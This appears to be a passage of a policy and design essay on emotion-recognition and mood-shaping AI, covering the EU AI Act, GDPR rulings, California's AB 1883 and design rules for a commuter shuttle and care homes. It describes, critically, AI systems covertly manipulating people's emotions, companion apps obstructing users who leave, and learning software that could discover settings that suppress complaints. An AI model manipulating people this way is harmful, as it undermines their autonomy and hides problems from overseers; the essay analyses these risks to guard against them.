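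One of the Commission's examples of a harmless system is an online music service that infers listeners' emotions and picks songs to suit their mood. Those listeners can turn the music off, and the Commission does not say whether it would still consider the service harmless if they could not.

Consent can also exempt a technique from the ban. The European Commission would allow software that uses subliminal methods to teach a language if users know about the methods and freely agree to them. That is sensible for an adult at home, but a worker's or resident's agreement is much weaker evidence of free choice, for the same reasons European regulators doubt employees' consent under the GDPR.

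### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whom an AI system exploits because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but nobody has to prove that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, since the law assumes that these people are less able to protect themselves.

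The Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include being unable to leave, so a healthy adult on a moving bus is not vulnerable in the Act's sense. The European Commission says that a social or economic situation can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt, but not loneliness, which anyone may experience. A worker who cannot afford to resign might qualify, depending on how poor they are. Being unable to leave could matter indirectly under Article 5(1)(a), because the Commission's description of manipulative techniques covers those that exploit "situational factors", which surely include a locked door.

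Care-home residents have a better claim. In one of the European Commission's examples, an assistive robot exploits an older person's situation and forces them into activities, which seriously worsens their mental health. The Commission is also readier to consider harm significant when it affects children, older people or people with disabilities. The five o'clock programme of dim light and slow music might be illegal if it left residents withdrawn for months, but almost certainly not if it only kept them quiet until supper.

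A home could also describe the programme as therapy. The bans on manipulation and exploitation do not affect lawful medical treatment, and the Commission would allow subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the patient or a legal representative gives explicit consent and the treatment meets medical standards. The resident's protection then depends mainly on those standards, since the representative may never have seen the programme in use.

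### What operators must do when sensing is lawful

Outside work and education, the Act allows companies to use emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) applies that label to call-centre software that assesses customers' moods, cameras that scan a concert audience for aggression, and smartwatches that monitor the wearer's emotions, even if only the wearer sees the results. A driverless taxi that read its passengers' faces for signs of tension would therefore also be high-risk, but a system that detects drowsy drivers is not.

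Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties should expose some of the weak accuracy figures that buyers now struggle to find. They are less useful for judging whether the operator has a good reason to want its passengers calm.

The duties are also not in force yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

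Until then, the Act mainly requires operators of lawful emotion recognition to notify the people exposed to it. Article 50(3) has imposed this duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice need not state the system's purpose. "This vehicle uses emotion recognition" would be enough, although a rider would not learn from it about the lights or why anyone wants her calm. The GDPR separately requires operators to say why they process personal data, but "passenger comfort" might satisfy that requirement. Fines for breaking the notice rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

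Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update European Commission adopts guidelines on Article 50* reminds operators that posting a notice does not make a forbidden use lawful. An employer that puts up a sign still cannot use AI to read its workers' emotions from their faces.

Suppliers of conversational AI must also design companions so that people learn they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The European Commission judges what is obvious from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed and observant person, a standard many care home residents with dementia do not meet. It wants companies to use this exception sparingly. But the rule requires that people be told only at the start of their first interaction, which does little for someone who forgets.

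The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from an operator's duties. A daughter who sets up a mood-sensing lamp in her mother's room at a care home would be exempt, but the home would not be if it installed the same lamp.

### Budapest Bank

Data-protection law restricted emotion recognition before the AI Act did. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings.

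The bank needed to show that its interests outweighed those of the people it recorded. The authority held that the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The EU later gave much the same reason for banning emotion recognition at work.

The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data with special protection under the GDPR. The bank lost even though its customers were not at work or in education, the settings covered by the AI Act's ban. A passenger or care-home resident could therefore use the same reasoning against a company that records their voice, without having to prove that the data is biometric. But the decision concerned one bank's practices, and an operator with a better reason and clearer information for customers might pass the test.

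### The Dutch regulator's reading

The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban at work and in education broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority considers the ban to cover software that identifies emotions as well as software that infers them, and to extend to home offices, distance learning, recruitment and course applications. The Commission's interpretation is largely the same.

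The Dutch authority goes further than the text of the Act by applying the ban to intentions. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the Act's general definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. The authority would ban software that watches video meetings for signs that an employee plans to resign. A court that followed the exact wording of the article might not, even though a manager could do more damage with a prediction that someone will resign than with a report that they looked sad.

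Outside work and education, the Dutch privacy regulator has relied on warnings. In July 2025 it called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and asked for strict regulation of its use in customer service, wearables and language models, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025).

### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

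The Californian law is broader than the European ban. It does not require biometric data, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications. Software that infers a worker's mood from chat messages would therefore be illegal in California but could be legal in Paris. The Californian law also depends on whether the person is an employee, not on where they are. The shuttle's riders are employees, so the employer could not use AI to read their emotions on the bus, whether or not the bus counts as a workplace.

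The law is narrower in other ways. It protects current employees, but not job applicants, customers, pupils or care-home residents. Public bodies, including school and transit districts, count as employers, so a school district may not use AI to read its teachers' emotions, though this law does not stop it from reading its pupils'. Monitoring a whole team's mood might also be lawful, since the ban concerns "an individual's" emotional state. That argument would be weak if the software scored each person and then averaged the scores.

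The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. It is unclear from the text whether an employer's violations are counted per worker, per day or per reading. For a shuttle with 50 riders, one violation per rider would cost at most $25,000. If each rider took 200 trips and every trip counted separately, the maximum would be $5 million.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek court orders, punitive damages and legal costs. Earlier drafts would have let employees sue, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Legislators removed that right, although a stray clause in the final text still mentions employees recovering a penalty. Workers will therefore depend mainly on officials, who cannot act unless somebody notices the software.

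### Does the safety exception cover reading emotions?

Accounts of AB 1883 differ on whether an employer may infer emotions for safety reasons. After the legislature passed the bill, HR Dive said it would permit surveillance tools to ensure safety. Under the final text, the ban does not stop an employer from using such a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the forbidden uses.

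Employers can read this wording as two separate permissions, one to use any tool for safety, including one that infers emotions, and one to use, for other purposes, any tool that does not. This is the more natural reading of "or otherwise". It also gives the words about safety an effect, since a camera that infers no emotions would be lawful without them.

Workers can reply that the condition at the end of the sentence applies to both halves. The clause would then only confirm that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. The bill's history gives this reading some support. The official summary of an earlier draft listed safety among the exemptions, while the summary of the final version lists only certain work on aircraft, defence, security and space under federal requirements. But legislators may have just moved the safety exemption into the main text.

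The chaptered text does not settle the matter. Its wording somewhat favours employers, but a cautious employer would not rely on it until a court or the Labor Commissioner has ruled. If employers are right, California's exception is looser than Europe's, because it does not require them to show that the monitoring is strictly necessary or to keep the data out of performance reviews.

The law could also face a constitutional challenge, though American courts are more likely to uphold limits on sensing than limits on what employers say.

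### Laws on manipulative and human-like AI

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids deploying AI with the aim of inciting people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes, so it does not cover a cabin that soothes its passengers. Since 2025, Illinois has forbidden licensed therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. This is a rare limit on emotion sensing in care, but it does not apply to a nursing home's lounge.

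New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires them to remind users that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. This suits forgetful people better than Europe's rule, which requires disclosure at the first interaction.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. They would forbid emotional manipulation and require companion services to offer an easy way to quit, without obstructing users who want to leave. These exit rules target the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users say goodbye. They would let a resident end a conversation with a machine, but would not help her get away from an AI-controlled lamp above her chair.

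### Mental integrity and freedom of thought

Broader principles in European human rights law might cover all of these systems. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity, and Article 10 protects freedom of thought. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects freedom of thought, and lets governments restrict how people express their beliefs but not what they think. The European Commission lists freedom of thought among the rights that emotion recognition can threaten.

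These rights do not depend on whether a system uses biometric data or AI, so in principle they could apply to a hidden change in lighting that no statute mentions. But it is hard to decide when an influence is serious enough to count as a violation. Music, architecture and a friend's company all change what people feel and think, and no court could treat them all as violations. The rights also mainly bind governments, so a resident of a private care home would usually have to argue that the state had failed to protect her. For now they are more useful for interpreting the AI Act than for suing an operator.

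### Where the gaps are

The table compares the main rules on sensing and shaping emotions in each setting.

| Setting | Sensing emotions in the EU | Shaping emotions in the EU | Sensing emotions under AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (private passengers) | Lawful with a notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Illegal only if manipulation is likely to cause significant harm | Not covered, unless an employer monitors its own staff |
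| Work | Illegal from biometric data, with narrow medical and safety exceptions; inference from text escapes the ban | Same harm test | Illegal from January 2027, including from text; safety exception unclear |
| Classroom | Same ban and exceptions as at work | Same harm test, with more weight on pupils' age | Teachers covered, pupils not |
| Care | Residents: lawful with a notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Same harm test, with more weight on age and disability | Staff covered, residents not |

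The lack of a ban in care settings is the hardest gap to justify. The EU banned emotion recognition at work and in education because the people who run those places have power over the people in them. A care home has at least as much power over a resident as an employer has over a worker, and the resident is less able to complain. A system that notices pain or terror in someone who cannot speak might do real good, but lawmakers could have kept that benefit by extending the ban to care with a medical exception, as they did for workplaces. The European Commission instead places care robots outside the ban altogether.

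Private passengers have a weaker case for special protection, because most journeys are short and many people can choose another way to travel. The AI Act gives no special protection to passengers who have no alternative.

Rules on shaping emotions are weak in every setting. An employer that plays slow music whenever the bus is late, without measuring anything, does not have to give notice, does not create a high-risk system and does not break any rule in AB 1883. A care home that did the same would not break the American rule on chemical restraint either.

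### Critics on both sides

Some critics want far broader bans. When the Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities jointly called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable". They recommended prohibiting it except for certain health or research uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities to ban emotion recognition wherever human rights are at stake, including the rights to privacy and a fair trial.

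Others think the existing ban gives up too many benefits or is too vague to follow. BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* reports that some respondents to the Dutch regulator's public consultation pointed to benefits such as monitoring stress and personalising lessons, while others complained that the Act lacks clear definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Act does not clearly distinguish moods from emotions. The Act also leaves open how the ban applies when reading emotions is only a secondary function, such as in software that mainly transcribes meetings.

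The complaint that the ban is vague is fair, but regulators could fix much of this with better guidance. The complaint that it sacrifices benefits is weaker for workplaces, where workers describe more strain than help and employers can ask people how they are. It is stronger for education, because an AI tutor that detects confusion can help a struggling pupil and the ban makes no exception for this. However, software can often detect the same problem from the pupil's answers.

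A total ban would protect residents and passengers, but it would also take mood-tracking watches from adults who bought them for their own use. The scientific case for a ban may also weaken, since the EU justified its rules partly by the poor reliability of emotion recognition, and newer models agree with human labels more often than older ones did. The argument from unequal power doesn't depend on accuracy, because a worker has more to fear from an employer that reads her feelings correctly.

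## Design rules that stand in for the missing exit

The law leaves most mood control to the operator, so people who cannot leave, such as passengers on a moving bus, depend heavily on the system's design. Leaving would end the influence and show the operator that something was wrong. A designer can achieve much of both effects without letting people leave, but doing so takes several separate features.

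### A sign, a switch and a neutral default

People cannot refuse an influence they have not noticed. In one driving experiment, they missed the coloured light in almost half of their responses. A small lamp could stay lit while the software is changing the cabin, with a caption such as "Lighting changed to calm riders during the delay". *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends that emotionally responsive AI identify itself at the start of each interaction and at regular intervals, both visually and audibly where possible. It proposes telling users that the machine is artificial and has no feelings. Riders also need to know what the machine is trying to make them feel. The lamp and caption should not reveal whose face triggered the change, because colleagues would then know who was tense.

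Someone who notices the influence then needs a way to refuse it without penalty. Software usually records what people choose, and a worker who expects a manager to see that record may put up with the lights rather than refuse. A switch that only cuts power to a seat's lamp and speaker leaves no record. If anyone needs to know how many people refuse, a counter can add one to the week's total without storing the seat or the time.

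The drawback of this privacy is that an operator loses nothing when riders press a switch, whereas the exit-cost model assumes that it loses something when customers leave. A designer can restore the pressure on the operator with a rule that stops the programme for everyone if more than a stated share of people refuse it.

Many people will never touch the switch. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*, Bland, who chaired the group that wrote an engineering standard on emotional AI, compares the problem to website cookie notices, which people ignore. The default therefore decides what happens to most riders. If the programme starts switched off, some people will miss a light they would have enjoyed, but that is a milder mistake than affecting people who would have objected, and they can correct it themselves. Safety warnings for drivers are an exception,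 because a driver who forgets to turn one back on could kill someone.

Every cabin has some kind of light, so "neutral" needs a definition. A workable one is the setting the operator would choose if nobody's mood mattered. The operator should record this setting before the system starts running, so that the default cannot drift towards amber.

### Separate sound and light for each person

One rider should be able to refuse without deciding for the other 49, and separate sound zones would allow that. Wolters, Giralt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Headrest-Integrated Loudspeakers for Enhanced Spatial Audio Immersion in Automotive Cabins*, note that headrest speakers have existed for more than 50 years but are still not standard in new cars. The speakers can create personal sound zones that distract other passengers less, and in the team's listening tests they could also improve how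 immersive audio sounded. The researchers, who work for Dolby, were interested in entertainment, but the same speakers would also serve riders who refuse. *Stereo Audio Rendering for Personal Sound Zones* (2026) cites studies of sound zones in homes and shared hospital spaces, so a care home's lounge might use them too.

The designer can keep the ceiling lighting white and give each seat a narrow lamp. Some light and sound will still reach the next seat, and the operator should measure how much. Scent, which some carmakers include in their mood features, spreads through the whole cabin, so a shared bus should not use it.

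### A safety range instead of maximum contentment

A system that aims for maximum contentment has no built-in stopping point. Bland warns that if a machine could make people slightly happier all the time, they might become desensitised to the feeling, and that people may need some bad experiences to learn how to handle them. This is speculation. A more immediate reason for a limit is that a fully contented rider has no motive to report a fault.

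The designer can instead set a range from a to b and give the software nothing to gain inside it. With the notation used earlier, where eₜ₊₁ is the next estimate of the person's feeling, the reward becomes

Rₜ = −max(0, a − eₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁ − b)

Suppose the safe range for a driver's arousal runs from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.6 the reward is already zero, its highest value, so the software gains nothing by acting. At 0.9 the penalty is 0.1, and the software acts to bring the driver back into the range. A small extra penalty for every change to the cabin makes it stop near 0.8 rather than continue to 0.3.

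The operator has to justify a and b by the harm that occurs outside them. For drivers that harm is crashes, and for a care-home resident it might be severe distress. Passengers' moods are rarely dangerous, so under this rule the system usually doesn't try to change them. But the rule cannot make a poor estimate accurate. A direct measure of danger, such as how long a driver has looked away from the road, is often better than arousal.

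*The rise of super-emotional intelligence* describes closed loops as "dual-use by construction", even when their makers intend them to relieve a listener's frustration. Anyone who can edit the two numbers that set the target range can turn a safety system into one that keeps people content, so the software should lock the range and log every change to it.

### Keeping readings in the machine, and correcting them

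Emotion readings do the most harm when they are stored and reach a manager or a sales team. To prevent this, a chip beside the sensor can estimate the feeling, send a command to a lamp and delete the estimate. Rochi and colleagues' video filter runs entirely on a phone, at 60 frames per second, though they avoided a server to save time, not to protect privacy. The filter changes images without estimating the viewer's feelings, so it shows only that a small device can carry out the response.

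A later software update could still send locally processed data elsewhere, so the operator also needs a rule about how the data may be used. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) would require fresh written consent before an organisation uses emotion data for a new purpose. This requirement is reasonable for customers who can say no, but a flat ban on using the readings for discipline, promotion or sales is safer for workers and residents, because their signatures are weak evidence of agreement.

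Even when nobody else sees the software's reading of a person's emotion, it can lead to the wrong response. Inoshita proposes that operators tell people which emotion the software attributed to them and with what confidence, and let them correct or reject the result. This would extend the existing right to correct personal data. Inoshita compares emotion software to a scale marked in grams, which nobody should trust to measure a difference of less than one gram. A related proposal, *Implementing Affective Sovereignty*, would assign a measurable penalty each time a system overrides a person's own interpretation of their emotions.

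People cannot correct an emotion reading they never see. In 2023 Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga pointed out that neither the GDPR nor the proposed AI Act required operators to tell people which emotion the software had detected.

A right to correct readings also needs limits. Riders should be able to mark a reading as wrong without naming the right emotion, because naming it would give the operator better data than its camera could collect. A driver should not be able to cancel a drowsiness warning by denying being tired, because other people's safety depends on whether the driver is awake.

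Some systems produce no emotion reading to correct. Bland points out that a language model may respond to a person's choice of words without calculating that they are, say, 40% angry. In that case, people need to be able to correct the response itself. If a resident tells a talking companion to stop consoling her, it should stop.

### Complaints and logs

People should be able to complain away from the bus, by phone or on paper, for days after any calming effect has worn off. Complaints should go to someone who does not run the system. The learning software should have no access to them, since it could otherwise find which settings keep people from complaining.

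Complaints may fall because riders are happier or only because they are less inclined to complain. Separating complaints about the cabin from complaints about lateness helps show which. If delays stay the same but complaints about them fall, the lights have probably made riders less likely to protest.

Outside auditors also need to know what the system did. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* proposes an audit trail with the date, location, proof of consent and origin of emotion data. Keeping these records could conflict with deleting the data quickly, but a log could leave out the rider's data and record each change to the light or sound, the target range, the software version and the name of anyone who altered the target. Auditors could not use this log to check the accuracy of deleted readings, so they would have to test the sensor separately on paid volunteers.

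### What designers have built

Published systems rarely come close to meeting these rules. *Reflective Computing*, a review by Akhtar, covers 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 in 17 conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery. Akhtar found them through personal knowledge of the field, earlier reviews and their reference lists.

Akhtar first noted what each system lacked to help people reflect, and grouped these notes into seven gaps. Each gap became a quality that coders could score as absent, partial or strong. A second researcher independently scored all 134 systems using a written codebook, and Akhtar made the final decision where the two disagreed. One of the seven qualities is whether people's pauses, emotions and reflections serve the people themselves.

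| Treatment of people's inner states | Systems |
|---|---|
| Covertly manipulates, surveils or exposes them | 13 |
| Paper does not say what happens to them | 56 |
| Paper describes a data practice, but not as a commitment | 63 |
| Makes serving the person an explicit commitment | 2 |

The 13 include the EmotionCheck wristband, which produces a false heartbeat, and a shirt that changes colour with the wearer's arousal, whether or not the wearer wants it to. Another, Fit4life, was deliberately designed to behave badly as a criticism of persuasive technology. The two with an explicit commitment are Casablanca and Spheres of Wellbeing.

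The coders initially agreed on 92% of these scores, but nearly all systems received the middle score, so chance could produce much of that agreement. A measure that corrects for chance was only 0.57, below the usual minimum of about 0.67. The review also covers research papers, not products, and a system may handle data carefully even if its paper doesn't cover the subject. Still, if even prominent researchers often leave it out, a buyer should not assume that a vendor has dealt with it.

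Systems seem to treat people better when users control the timing of interactions. Ten of the 51 systems that set the timing themselves covertly manipulated, surveilled or exposed people, compared with none of the 41 that left it to the user. This does not prove that user control prevents abuse, since considerate designers may both give users control and treat them well. The second coder also noticed seven systems that inferred a person's state and gave the person no way to dispute the inference.

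### The IEEE standards

Designers can consult IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), which is free to read and published by IEEE, an international engineering association. According to the IEEE working group's page, the standard is meant to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation" and covers systems that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. Slow music on a timer does none of these things, so it probably falls outside the standard.

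Bland says the group spent five years on the standard and found no single ethical theory that everyone would accept. The group therefore concentrated on openness. Developers and operators must explain what a system is for, what it can probably do, why they chose the technology and its users, and whether they should restrict its release. Critics can later compare these claims with what happened. In IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*, written before the standard was published, Bland said makers were responsible for explaining to everyone affected how a system selects emotional data and acts on it.

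Openness makes an audit possible, but a shuttle operator could fully document that it wants fewer complaints and still give riders no way to turn the system off. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that standards like this can complement legislation where developers need detailed recommendations. They are weaker where the operator doesn't want to follow them.

A companion document, IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), covers AI companions and assistants. About 70 people worked on its 29 recommendations, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. Under these recommendations, developers should avoid manipulation and flattery, protect vulnerable users, and design for well-being instead of time spent in the app. A care home choosing a talking companion could make them a condition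 of purchase, but they do not cover devices that are neither companions nor assistants, such as the lamp in its lounge.

### Where the rules fail

An unused switch is hard to interpret. Riders may like the lights, or they may not know about the switch or trust it. If each rider has a 3% chance of refusing, as in the earlier example, and they decide independently, the chance that none of 100 riders refuses is

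0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A refusal rate of zero should make an auditor suspicious. The auditor could ask riders to find the switch, and ask them in private what they think would happen if they used it.

Refusing can also make someone conspicuous, because a single white lamp in a row of amber ones is easy to spot. A neutral default largely solves this, since people who refuse just do nothing, but it may expose the people who accept, whose amber lamps suggest that they are anxious. Sound from a headrest is more discreet.

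Many people with dementia cannot use any of these controls. A resident may not connect the switch with the light, so someone else has to refuse for her. Staff can run the programme in short sessions, watch for signs of distress and end it when they see any. Because staff benefit from a quiet lounge, a relative or outside advocate should also have the power to stop it. Refusal by others is a poor substitute for the resident's own choice, which is a good reason to prefer objects she can push away.

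Operators can also use controls as an excuse for not offering an alternative. An employer might point to the off switch whenever riders complain that there is no second bus. An auditor who checks only the switch would not notice the employer using it this way.

### When to leave feelings alone

The working questions about manipulation sometimes show that a system should not be built at all. If the operator caused the distress and can fix the cause, it should spend the money on that instead. A system that works only while people misunderstand it cannot be run honestly, so it should not be built. Neither should a system that affects everyone in a shared room, including those who object, unless it relieves serious distress or prevents injury. Making the majority more comfortable does not justify such a system when the others have to come back every day. Ordinary pleasant surroundings, such as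 a warm lamp that stays the same every evening, remain acceptable because they do not respond to anyone's anger.

### A specification for the shuttle

These rules remove the shuttle's cameras, adaptive ceiling light and soothing announcements. Riders get accurate information and, if they ask for it, music or warm light at their own seat. The numbers below are for a 50-seat bus and are starting points for negotiation, not established standards.

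| Requirement | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|
| No device estimates riders' feelings. | Inspect the hardware and software; find no such function. |
| Ceiling light and shared speakers keep one published setting, except for safety and travel announcements. | Measure light and sound on 20 unannounced trips, at least 10 of them delayed. |
| Riders hear the cause of a delay and a new arrival time within 3 minutes of the dispatcher knowing. | Compare announcements with dispatch records; 90% on time, and 80% of arrival estimates within 5 minutes of the truth. |
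| Seat music and warm light start switched off on every trip. A caption states their purpose. | Test all 50 seats. |
| The off switch works within 2 seconds and leaves no individual record. | Test all 50 switches; search stored and transmitted data for seat numbers and names. |
| Sound from one seat adds no more than 1 decibel to the noise at the next. | Measure at 10 pairs of seats with the engine running. |
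| The programme stops for review if riders switch it off within 5 minutes in more than 20% of uses. | Compare weekly totals of uses and early refusals. |
| Nobody uses shuttle data for discipline, promotion or sales. | Interview managers and inspect staff files; find no use. |
| Only an outside reviewer and staff representatives receive complaints first. | Submit 10 test complaints; all arrive, and riders get an answer within 10 working days. |

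The employer should count complaints for three months before introducing the seat programme. Winter brings more delays, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, and the software should offer the programme on only a random half of delayed trips. The reviewer then compares complaints about lateness per 1,000 rider trips between the two groups.

Suppose riders make 40 such complaints per 1,000 trips without the programme and 20 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the reviewer needs about 1,140 rider trips with the programme and the same number without, or 23 full buses each. The real number is higher because people on the same bus react to the same delay. A smaller effect could take years to detect on one route, so the reviewer should also ask riders the next morning whether they had wanted to complain but decided not to.

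If complaints about lateness halve while delays stay just as long, the employer suspends the programme until the reviewer has found out why. Riders who chose the music may have minded the delays less, and the reviewer can allow the programme to resume if their answers support that. Meanwhile, the employer must publish the number and length of delays every month, and what it has done to reduce them.
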